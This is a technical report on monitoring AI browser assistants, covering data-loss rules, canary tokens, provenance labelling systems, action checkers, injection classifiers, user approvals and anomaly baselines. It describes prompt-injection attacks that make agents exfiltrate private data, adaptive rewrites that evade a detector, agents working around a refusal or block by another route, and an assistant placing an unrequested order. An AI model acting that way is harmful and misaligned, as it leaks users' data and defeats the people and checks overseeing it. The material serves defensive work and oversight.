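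### Matching the content

Suppose a company document contains the line "Dana Okafor, account 4471-0926, owes £8,420 for the March delivery." A data-loss-prevention rule could look for it in another site's form as follows:

1. An administrator describes the sensitive data. The description might be a pattern (four digits, a hyphen, four more digits), a list of customers' names, or a set of fingerprints taken from the document.
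2. When the user or the assistant pastes or uploads something, the software extracts the text.
3. The software compares the text with the description. One way to take fingerprints is to hash every run of five consecutive words. The example line has ten words and therefore six such runs, and the software counts how many of them reappear.
4. If enough matches, the rule logs the event, warns the user or blocks the transfer.

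This works well for verbatim copies, but assistants often summarise and translate. The summary "One customer is more than eight thousand pounds behind" discloses the debt without the name, the account number or any of the six runs. A French translation wouldn't contain any of the runs either, but it would probably keep the name and account number, so a pattern could still catch it. Encoding can also stop a simple pattern from matching. A space in a web address often becomes `%20`, for example, so the software should decode addresses before comparing them.

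A language model could compare meanings instead of words, which would give it a better chance of recognising the summary above. But it would sometimes be wrong, and an attacker could try to mislead it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system with a prompted content checker of this kind.

Content matching also provides little evidence of where data came from. If the supplier already had Dana Okafor's address from an earlier order, its presence in a form does not show that the assistant copied it from the company's document.

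### Planted markers

A planted marker is an invented value that exists in only one place, so its appearance anywhere else is strong evidence of a transfer. Security teams often call these values canaries or honeytokens. To test an assistant, a team could proceed like this:

1. Add a fictional customer to the company's document, with an account reference such as `QX7-0193` that appears nowhere else.
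2. Put a different reference in each of the other sources, such as the customer database and the webmail, and keep a private list of which is where.
3. Give the assistant ordinary tasks that use these sources.
4. Search for the references in browser history, network logs and the records of a test site that the team controls.

If `QX7-0193` appears in the test site's log, the data came from the document. The log entry also records when the reference arrived and whether it was in a form or a web address.

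Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, ran an experiment close to this. They stored a secret about a fictional Project Alpha in an agent's internal knowledge base, then had the agent summarise a web page with hidden instructions. When an attack worked, the agent requested a web address containing the secret, and the researchers' server logged the request. Each address included an identifier for the version of the instructions, so the researchers could tell from the log which version had worked. Success rates ranged from 72.4% for Grok 4 to zero for several other models. The models are now old and the agent used a web-search tool instead of a full browser, but the logging method would work just as well with current assistants.

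Markers produce few false alarms, although a backup system or an indexing tool may copy them legitimately. Their main weakness is that they miss many transfers, so a marker that never reappears is weak evidence that nothing leaked. If an assistant copies 20 records at random from a database of 1,000, a single marker has only a 2% chance of being among them. With 50 markers, the chance that at least one is copied rises to about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the assistant sends a summary of the records instead, it may omit every marker.

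### Provenance labels

A provenance label records where a piece of data came from and can stay with the data even when its wording changes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts provenance checks with "fragile string matching".

First, the software gives every piece of text a label for its source when the assistant reads it. Second, any text derived from several sources carries the union of their labels. If text *y* draws on texts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

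L(*y*) = L(*x*₁) ∪ L(*x*₂) ∪ … ∪ L(*x*ₙ).

Third, before the assistant writes text to a site, the software checks whether every label on that text permits sending it there.

Consider an assistant that uses three sites. The company has set these rules:

| Label | Source | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|---|
| D | Company documents, docs.example.org | Documents, customer database |
| C | Customer database, crm.example.net | Customer database |
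| S | Supplier, shop.example.com | All three sites |

The office manager asks the assistant to add a new customer from a document to the database, include a note of the current paper price, and then order ten boxes of paper for the office.

| Text the assistant writes | Labels | Destination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's address, from the document | D | Customer database | Permitted |
| Note combining the address with the supplier's price | D, S | Customer database | Permitted |
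| Quantity "10", from the manager's request | None | Supplier | Permitted |
| Customer's address, entered by mistake for delivery | D | Supplier | Forbidden |

The test catches the mistaken delivery address without any rules specific to addresses. It would also catch a French translation if the translation kept its label.

### How labels spread

That proviso is hard to satisfy because a language model's output does not show which parts of the input produced it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains the resulting problem, known as label explosion. The only safe assumption is that all of the model's output carries the labels of all of its input.

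In the example, the assistant has read the document and the supplier's page before it orders the paper. A cautious monitor therefore gives the quantity "10" the labels D and S. Data labeled D may not go to the supplier, so the monitor flags the harmless order. If the assistant has also read an existing customer's record, its output also gets the label C and may go only to the customer database. Every later write to the other two sites then raises an alarm until the user starts a new conversation.

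The problem gets worse quickly as the assistant reads more sources. Gemini can draw on up to ten tabs for one answer. If each source independently has an 80% chance of permitting a given destination, the chance that all ten permit it is about 11% (0.8¹⁰).

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes replacing all-or-nothing labels with soft ones that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. The quantity "10" might then pass because it carries almost no information about the document. The idea is appealing, but somebody would have to choose a threshold, and a patient attacker could try to stay below it.

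### CaMeL and FIDES

The underlying theory, information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. Two 2025 systems, CaMeL and FIDES, brought it to prominence for AI agents. Both build on the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model plans the task without access to untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads that content but cannot use tools.

CaMeL comes from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before reading any data. For the customer record, a simplified program might be:

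```python
doc = read_page("https://docs.example.org/new-customer")
address = quarantined_model("Find the postal address", doc)
fill_field("https://crm.example.net/new", "address", address)
```

An interpreter runs the program line by line. It attaches the document's label to `doc`, passes it on to `address`, and checks the destination before running the third line. Hidden text in the document could make the quarantined model return a false address, but it could not add a fourth line that sends the address elsewhere. Labels also spread to fewer values, because the interpreter tracks exactly which variables went into each one.

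In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on several agents working together. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. The remaining weakness was in the messages between agents. In one demonstration, an agent read job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent summarised the result and passed it to a third agent as part of an ordinary request. The third agent treated the whole message as trusted and emailed the details to an outside address.

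The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels on the data, which reduced the rate to 0.0%. The tests set no rules on where data could go, so they show that CaMeL protects the plan but do not measure its checks on destinations. An assistant that hands work from a desktop app to a browser extension could lose labels in a similar way.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time and gives each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If one source allows readers A, B and C and another allows B, C and D, text derived from both may go only to B and C. This is the same test as in the three-site example, expressed as the intersection of the permitted readers. The integrity label records whether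 an outsider could have influenced the data. FIDES can refuse an important action, such as a payment, if untrusted text influenced the decision to take it.

FIDES stops labels from spreading by hiding a tool's result from the planning model whenever showing it would make the conversation's labels stricter. The planning model receives a variable name instead, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the next step depends on the contents, the quarantined model can return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, and a rule may let it through, but ten of them are enough to single out one customer among 1,024.

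Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, 152 planted instructions succeeded. With the label rules in force, none did. The share of tasks completed without any attack shows the cost:

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
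| Label rules, nothing hidden from the model | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Label rules with FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In the middle row, where nothing was hidden, label explosion cut success on Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%, as untrusted labels quickly spread to the whole conversation. FIDES recovered some of the loss, except in travel, where GPT-4o struggled to use the variables correctly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that the performance loss from their system tends to shrink as models improve, so today's loss is probably smaller than the table suggests.

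FIDES still doesn't detect information that an assistant reveals through its choices. For example, if the assistant opens one supplier page for customers who owe money and another for those who don't, the supplier can learn who is in debt without receiving any labelled text.

### Labels inside the browser

Browsers are a harder setting than AgentDojo because a click may follow a link or delete an account, while a tool called "send email" has an obvious effect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. Since the planner could not look at the screen, it had to write branches in advance for cookie banners, failed clicks and other surprises. The average plan needed about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer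 tasks. The researchers left out rules on data flow because a bare click contains so little information to which such rules could apply.

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a less restrictive approach. They first measured how often an instruction planted on one page made an assistant write private data it had read earlier on another. They reported that this happened in 99 of 150 runs with ChatGPT Atlas. With Comet, it happened in 92 of 150 runs using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 of 150 using Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted only data that matched the target exactly, so a summary would not have qualified.

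Data also moved without an attack. In one test, a page contained a frame showing a page from another origin, and the user asked for a summary of everything visible. The agent copied the framed page's private data into the outer page every time. The researchers saw no such transfers when the same kinds of pages were opened one after another without a planted instruction.

The SOPGuard defence keeps a database alongside the conversation. Each entry contains a piece of text, labels for the origins it came from, and the earlier entries it depends on. When the assistant writes something new, SOPGuard asks the model which earlier entries it used and gives the new text the combined labels of only those entries. Before the assistant types into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, it pauses and asks the user.

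SOPGuard cut unapproved transfers to zero on the researchers' main benchmark, with no measurable loss of task success and 2% to 6% more running time. When GPT-5.4 and o3 labelled the sources of their data, their labels overlapped with human annotators' labels by at least 95.5% (100% is a perfect match), even when the data came from ten origins. Labelling everything in the history consistently scored poorly on the same measure.

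However, this relies on the same model that an attacker is trying to mislead. In a further test, planted text included instructions to attribute the data to the wrong page. These attacks raised the leak rate only slightly, but Wang and colleagues accept that stronger ones may exist.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that origins are too coarse a basis for labels. A shop's page can contain the operator's prices, strangers' reviews and the user's saved card, all from one origin. SPIDES relies on site operators to label individual page elements with whether the content is trustworthy and who may read it. As in FIDES, the software hides untrusted or confidential elements behind variables. If the assistant asks to see one, the labels on its whole conversation become stricter and stay that way.

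The test used 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required a transfer between origins, and 56 attacks. The researchers used a harsh assumption, that the attacker could choose a model's output whenever the model read untrusted text. Under that assumption, no attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. Many of these attacks stayed within one origin or triggered a harmful action without moving data, and SOPGuard does not check for either.

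SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. With two of the five models, it had the best result of any system tested, including the unprotected agent. With Claude Opus 5.5, this was partly because hiding passwords from the main model avoided some safety refusals.

Two features limit the use of SPIDES for monitoring. Operators would have to label their pages, much as they already describe buttons for screen readers, and wrong labels would leave data exposed or block harmless work. SPIDES also lets confidential data go to any site if no untrusted text has influenced the assistant. This rule makes sense against attackers, but an assistant that overreaches without being attacked could send a customer's address to the wrong supplier without triggering a check.

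### Chrome's origin sets

Google's origin sets limit which origins the assistant may read from and write to during a task, instead of labelling each piece of data. Parker adds that Chrome withholds a frame's content if the frame's origin is not in these sets. This should prevent the framed-page leak in SOPGuard's tests, at least when the frame is unrelated to the task.

Chrome also checks the web addresses the model writes and allows only known, public ones. An address the model has just built to include a customer's name should fail this check, which blocks many transfers through URL parameters. A page can also send the browser to a new origin on its own, and a separate model checks those navigations.

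Origin sets cannot distinguish two pieces of data from the same task. In the three-site example, the assistant needs to read the document and write to both the database and the supplier. Once all three sites are in the sets, the customer's address may go to either writable site. Labels would block sending it to the supplier. But origin sets need no cooperation from websites and do not spread as the assistant reads more. Chrome already has at least a simpler version of them. Parker gives no figures for leaks prevented or tasks lost.

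### Logging a forbidden flow or blocking it

All of these systems except planted markers can either record a forbidden transfer or stop it. Chrome's data-protection log labels each outcome Detected, Warned, Blocked, Allowed or Bypassed. An investigator should read "Blocked" as an attempt and look for a second one by another route, since some assistants work around obstacles. "Detected" means the rule matched, and the data may well have reached the other site.

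Only blocking protects data that can't be retrieved once shared, such as a customer list posted in public, but it either breaks tasks or interrupts users with frequent questions. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. At the higher rate, an employee who delegated 20 such tasks a day would answer about 37 requests. The researchers assumed that users always distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones, but few people would still do so by the thirtieth request of the day.

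Logging lets the assistant finish its work, and a wrong label only wastes a reviewer's time. But a monitor that only logs usually leaves all content visible to the model, so it loses the precise labels that FIDES and SPIDES get by hiding content. It must either flag nearly everything or rely on the model to identify its own sources, as SOPGuard does. For now, a company might reasonably block transfers of its most sensitive records to unapproved sites and log the rest, including transfers that a user approved.

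## Checking each action against the user's request

Provenance labels would not catch the unrequested paper order, because an order for ten boxes might not contain any restricted data. A monitor has to compare the action with what the office manager asked for, either by applying fixed rules about kinds of action or by using a second model to check whether the action serves the task.

### Classes of action

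A company could start with rules like these:

| Class | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open a product page | Allow and log |
| Draft | Write an email without sending it | Allow and log |
| Send | Email the supplier | Ask, unless the request named the recipient |
| Pay | Place an order | Always ask |
| Delete | Cancel an order | Always ask |
| Change permissions | Share a folder | Ask, and block sharing outside the company |

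*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of risky web actions, reserves "ask" for actions whose authority, scope or intent is unclear. Blocking all such actions would stop legitimate work, and allowing them would let the assistant decide its own permissions.

Such rules are much easier to apply to a named tool call than to a click:

```
send_email(to="sales@shop.example.com", subject="Paper prices")
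click(element=39)
```

The `send_email` command specifies the action and the recipient, but the effect of the `click` command depends on what element 39 does on that page. The software can look up the element's label, but the site wrote that label. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can change the label an assistant reads without changing what a person sees. A button labelled "Next page" for the assistant could submit a payment. The paper recommends reading the form's destination, method and field values just before the click, because these determine what the browser will send. This works well for ordinary forms, but many sites handle clicks with their own scripts, whose effects are harder to predict.

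Accurate labels can also mislead. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) found that a model rated clicking "Checkout" as high-risk, even though this does not necessarily place an order. Models made a similar mistake with the intermediate steps of a passport application, where only the final "Submit" had legal consequences. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) therefore separates clicks that commit the user to an outcome from clicks that only prepare for a later one.

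The WebGuard dataset contains 4,939 actions from 193 real websites. Annotators labelled each one SAFE (trivial and immediately reversible), LOW (minor, reversible and affecting only the user) or HIGH (significant or irreversible, or with effects on other people). GPT-4o, the most accurate general model, chose the right label 57.5% of the time on average. Zheng and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on part of the data. It recognised 90.2% of high-risk actions on new websites of the kinds it had trained on, but only 66.8% on social and entertainment sites, which were not in its training data. The general models tested are now old, so current ones may well do better. The tests included no deliberate attacks and did not measure delay.

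WebGuard's labels also need adjusting for data transfers. They count typing without submitting as safe, but a page's scripts can read and send text while the assistant is still typing it.

A risk label cannot show whether an action was unexpected, since ordering ten boxes of paper is high-risk by WebGuard's definition even if the manager asked for them. *OSGuard* (2026) comes closer to showing this by labelling each action as advancing the task, harmless but off-task, or risky beyond what the task requires. Assigning these labels requires checking the user's request as well as the page.

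### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

In Chrome, a planning model reads web pages and chooses each step, so text on a page can mislead it. Google added the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini, to review each step before the browser carries it out. Parker describes the process as follows:

1. The planning model proposes an action.
2. The Critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content.
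3. The Critic approves or rejects the action according to whether it serves the user's stated goal.
4. If the Critic approves, Chrome carries out the action. If it rejects, the planning model receives feedback and can make a new plan. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

Parker does not list the metadata. For the unrequested order, it might amount to this:

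```
Goal:    Compare prices for A4 paper
Action:  click
Site:    https://shop.example.com
Effect:  submits an order
```

The Critic could reject this order without reading the product review that contained the planted instruction. But Parker rules out only direct poisoning from the web, so an attacker may still have an indirect route. If the metadata includes a button's label, or text that the planning model is about to type, some of the attacker's words could reach the Critic.

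Keeping page content from the Critic also removes information it might need. For example, if a supplier hides its prices until visitors create an account, the Critic would receive the assistant's proposal to create an account during a price comparison but could not check the reason for it. Parker accepts that the Critic has less context but argues that approving or rejecting a step is simpler than planning one.

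Google tests Chrome's defences with automatically generated attack sites, but Parker does not report the results or the Critic's error rate and delay. Vetoes would be useful to an employer's monitor because each one marks an action that the assistant proposed and another model classified as off-task. Parker does not mention a way to export the vetoes.

### Measured results for similar checkers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a similar checker in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the tool results, which may contain planted instructions, and the agent's prose, which might persuade the checker to approve a bad action. In tests, including both made the checker worse at catching overreach. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions,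 but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The checker works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs towards blocking, and the model then reasons at more length about anything the quick check flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full process. However, the full process missed 17% of overreach, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

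In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to have its history overwritten. A browser checker would have the same problem, and the effect of a click is harder to determine than that of a typed command.

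In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested a checker for agents that operate a screen. They count an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful step can still count as aligned. This definition is close to asking whether the user requested the action, either explicitly or by reasonable implication.

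The DeAction checker receives the current screenshot and a written summary of earlier steps. Human annotators had labelled 1,000 of the 2,264 actions in its test set as misaligned. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, the best of four models, 89.9% of DeAction's alerts were correct (its precision), and it caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions (its recall). Misaligned actions would be much rarer in real use, which would lower the precision.

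In live tests with the faster GPT-5.1 Instant, checking took 7.2 seconds of the average 28.1-second step. DeAction cut successful attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60% to 6%, but the attacks came from an existing benchmark and nobody had adapted them to DeAction. It caught planted instructions more easily than the agents' own mistakes.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives its checker the user's request, the proposed action and the source of each value in that action, with an excerpt from each source. It instructs the checker to treat any commands in the excerpts as evidence of an attack. The excerpts would help with the supplier that hides its prices, but they also expose the checker to text that an attacker may have written.

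### Classifiers that scan pages

A page classifier looks for planted instructions without judging what the assistant does next. OpenAI's *o3 cua system card* describes one used in 2025 for the Operator agent, which examined the current screenshot and paused the task if it found something suspicious. Chrome scans every page the assistant reads while the planning model is working, which reduces the added delay, and then blocks actions based on flagged content. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) proposes a similar parallel check that a user can override.

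Perplexity's BrowseSafe benchmark originally had 14,719 pages. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) expanded it to 38,675 pairs, each containing a page with a planted instruction and the same page without it. A classifier therefore cannot score well merely by learning which topics or layouts attackers favour. In 32,187 pairs, the instruction came from a real website.

They trained two small classifiers, called BrowseSafe-Guard, for text and screenshots. The table gives the classifiers' results on 9,175 test pairs. F1 combines precision and recall. The recall figures are calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates.

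| What the classifier receives | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate | Delay per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98.3% | 98% | 1.4% | 213 ms |
| Markdown (simplified text) | 93.3% | 94% | 7.4% | 81 ms |
| Accessibility tree | 93.0% | 92% | 5.8% | 144 ms |
| Screenshot | 93.3% | 93% | 6.1% | 181 ms |

A stricter threshold for Markdown cut the false-positive rate to 0.9%, but recall fell to about 84%. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model on text, had an F1 of about 91% to 92% and flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. BrowseSafe-Guard had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection. Perplexity found the real injections with an existing classifier and a list of text patterns, so the benchmark doesn't include real injections that both methods missed.

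Chen and colleagues then adapted attacks to BrowseSafe-Guard. They placed it in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and let an automated attacker rewrite each instruction up to 64 times. BrowseSafe-Guard had blocked 94.5% of pages containing the original instructions, but the attacker succeeded on 60.4% of tasks within eight attempts and 84.2% within 64. Without BrowseSafe-Guard, the attacker succeeded on 78.9% and 93.6%, respectively. Blocking also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%.

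These results support Vardanyan's argument that detection usually makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate that type of attack. A page classifier may still be more useful for monitoring than it appears from the final success rates, because an attacker who needs many attempts will probably trigger alerts, unless they can practice on their own copy of the assistant.

Users may not notice successful attacks. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed files, messages or other stored data, the protected agent also completed the user's task, so a correct answer is little evidence that the agent did nothing else.

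### Approvals and refusals as evidence

Chrome also asks the user before the assistant visits certain banking and medical sites or signs in with a saved password. A monitor can use each answer to infer what the user wanted, but refusals are usually more informative than approvals.

A refusal is good evidence that the user did not want the action, although they may have changed their mind. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so the monitor should watch the rest of the task closely. If the manager refuses to let the assistant order ten boxes and it then emails the supplier to request them, the monitor should raise an alert, even if company rules normally permit such emails.

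Approvals are weaker evidence because people often give them by habit. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it, while the automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

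The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic checker. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents, often because users had switched on automatic approval.

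People judge an agent's actions better when the approval prompt gives them more information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. An ordinary approval prompt doesn't reveal the problem, because the recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless.

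In one experiment, 80 volunteers approved or refused an assistant's permission requests. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe ones. When the prompt also showed the original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. With a version that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, they approved 24.2%, though the difference from the full-log version could be due to chance. The extra information roughly doubled the median decision time, from 16 to 33 seconds. Few users would spend half a minute on every prompt, so an assistant should probably save this level of detail for consequential actions.

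The prompt shown to the user must also describe the real action. Irshad and colleagues discuss attacks that make an assistant display a misleading summary or push the dangerous part out of view. Their method builds the prompt from the pending browser action, displays it outside the web page, and checks the action again before carrying it out. In 24 scenarios, it cut the attack success rate to zero, from 68% to 100% depending on the model, and the agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. A program answered the prompts instead of real users, so the test shows that the prompts were accurate but not that people would read them.

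If the event record keeps the wording of each prompt, a monitor can compare that wording with the action the browser took. The monitor should not treat past approvals as proof of what the user considers normal. It may also have fewer human approvals to use in future. In late October 2026 Anthropic planned to make automatic checking the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

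### Whether a checker repeats the assistant's mistakes

Chrome's planning model and the Critic are both built with Gemini, so the Critic might approve an action because of the same error that led the planning model to propose it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that adding more checkers may help less than it seems, because models with the same blind spot can all give the same wrong answer.

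Google's design partly addresses this objection by giving the two models different inputs and different jobs. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that this can work even when the two models are identical. They tested 15 models both as agents and as injection detectors. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had flagged it when asked only to look for attacks. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, both flagged and followed the instruction on 15.8% of pages.

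Withholding the page from the checker is a less convincing answer to overreach. If the assistant treats "compare prices" as permission to create an account, a checker built from the same model may do the same, even without seeing the page. Checkers can also miss problems that develop over several steps. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that reviewed a food-ordering assistant's conversations. The model caught fewer than a quarter of the systematic problems that human reviewers confirmed, and missed those that depended on information from earlier turns, such as what was in the cart.

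A person clicking through prompts may not be a very independent check either. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic checker missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those 116 (5%). Of the 937 commands the checker blocked, the testers caught 137 (15%). People and the checker tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because those looked less dangerous. A fixed rule that every payment needs approval at least does not depend on a model recognising the danger, though the software must still correctly identify the payment.

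### An ambiguous request

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to "cancel the duplicate paper order". The supplier's site lists orders 5123 and 5130, both for ten boxes, and the assistant decides to cancel 5130. The manager may have placed that order by clicking twice, or a colleague may have placed it for the Leeds office, in which case nobody asked the assistant to cancel it.

| Evidence | Manager clicked twice | Colleague ordered for Leeds |
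|---|---|---|
| Request | "Cancel the duplicate paper order" | Same |
| Proposed action | Click "Cancel order" for 5130 | Same |
| Scan for planted instructions | Nothing found | Same |
| Page content | Same buyer and address on both orders | Different buyer and address on 5130 |

A checker that receives only the request and the action cannot tell these cases apart. Giving it the page as well would let it compare the addresses, but would also expose it to any text planted there. Running the task a second time may not help either. *AttriGuard* (2026) compares the proposed action with those from a separate run of the agent and tells its checker to allow the action if it matches one of them. If both runs mistake the Leeds order for a duplicate, the checker will allow the cancellation.

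Claude Code's checker should block a similar error. In Anthropic's example, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The checker treats that choice as unauthorised because the user never identified the job. It is unclear how reliably the checker does this. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account, describes a test with 128 scenarios based on four tasks, including job cancellation. The system let through 81% of the risky actions, some of which never reached the checker. The checker missed 70% of the risky actions it reviewed. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human verification.

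For the paper order, the best response is to ask the manager, even though this is unnecessary if the manager did click twice. The prompt should include the details that distinguish the two cases, such as "Cancel order 5130, placed by a colleague for delivery to Leeds?" If the prompt is only "Cancel the duplicate order?", the manager will probably say yes in both cases.

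## Detecting unusual behaviour, and the problem of false alarms

Many organisations have no record of what the user asked the assistant to do, so they cannot check its actions against the request. A detector can still compare new activity with a baseline, a statistical description of normal activity, and raise an alert when the two differ enough.

An action can be unusual without being unexpected. The office manager's first order from a new supplier is unusual even if the manager asked for it. If an assistant ticks a newsletter box during every order without being asked, that action looks normal after a few weeks.

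Researchers have paid less attention to building baselines of an AI agent's normal behaviour than to checking its actions against its task. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 studies, nine of them on detecting anomalies. Six of the nine judge behaviour in context, for instance against the task's goal or a safety rule, and only two rely mainly on signals learned from earlier runs.

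### Building the baseline

A company could build a baseline like this:

1. Decide whose behaviour it describes. A separate baseline for each user and assistant is the most precise, but a team's baseline has more data.
2. Collect several weeks of browser, device and audit logs, and remove any known incidents.
3. Convert the records into features, which are measurements that a program can compare.
4. Calculate each feature's normal range. For a number such as actions per minute, the usual measure is *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, the distance of a new value *x* from the average *μ* in standard deviations *σ*.
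5. Choose the alert threshold using later days that did not contribute to the baseline.

These features don't require the user's request:

| Feature | How to calculate it | What it could reveal | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites visited in sequence | Probability of each move from one site to the next | Visit to webmail during a shopping task | New kind of task |
| Actions per minute | Clicks, form submissions and page loads | Assistant active in an account that only a person normally uses | Faster model |
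| Time since the last human input | Time since the last physical key press or mouse movement | Activity that continues after the user has left | Long task that the user delegated |
| First use of a site or permission | Search of past records for the same user | New destination for data | New project |
| Reading followed by writing elsewhere | Submission on one site soon after a read on another | Cross-site transfer | Copying that the user requested |

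Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a technology company with 200 people and about 415,000 log events a day. Data-volume baselines that ignored the time of day raised alerts on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 unusual bursts of copying between data centres. An assistant that runs a scheduled report every night could cause the same problem.

Activity that continues for long enough can also become part of the baseline. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of security logs, warns that statistical detectors lose sensitivity when odd behaviour persists, and that steady automated activity can become statistically normal while remaining implausible for a human. A fixed limit, such as an alert on any payment made more than an hour after the last human input, avoids this because it does not adapt.

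### Scoring the order of sites

The simplest sequence model considers only the current site and the next one. For a session that visits sites *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the score is

*S* = Σ −log₂ P(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*ᵢ),

where the sum covers every move in the session. P(*b* | *a*) is the estimated probability that a session now on site *a* goes to site *b* next. Likely moves add little to the score and unlikely ones add a lot. With base-2 logarithms, halving the probability adds one point.

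If a move has never occurred before, its estimated probability would be zero and its score infinite. The detector can avoid this by adding one to every count:

P(*b* | *a*) = (past moves from *a* to *b* + 1) / (all past moves from *a* + number of possible destinations).

Suppose there are 20 possible destinations and the history contains 236 moves from each site, so the denominator is always 256. The table compares an ordinary office task with a session like the Comet attack, in which a request to summarise a forum post led to the theft of a one-time code.

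| Session | Move | Past moves | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Webmail to documents | 63 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Documents to customer database | 63 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Customer database to webmail | 127 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Ordinary** | **Total** | | | **5** |
| Odd | Forum to account page | 0 | 1/256 | 8 |
| Odd | Account page to webmail | 15 | 1/16 | 4 |
| Odd | Webmail to forum | 1 | 1/128 | 7 |
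| **Odd** | **Total** | | | **19** |

The totals are comparable only because both sessions have three moves. An ordinary session with 30 similar moves would score about 50. Dividing by the number of moves corrects for length but can hide a short attack in a long session. If the three odd moves came after 27 ordinary ones, the average would rise only from 1.7 to 2.1. A better rule is to take the highest total for any three consecutive moves. In this example, that total would still be at least 19.

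The score would miss the unrequested paper order because the assistant never left the supplier's site. The company could treat "supplier, reading" and "supplier, ordering" as separate states, but people often order after comparing prices, so the move between them would probably look normal.

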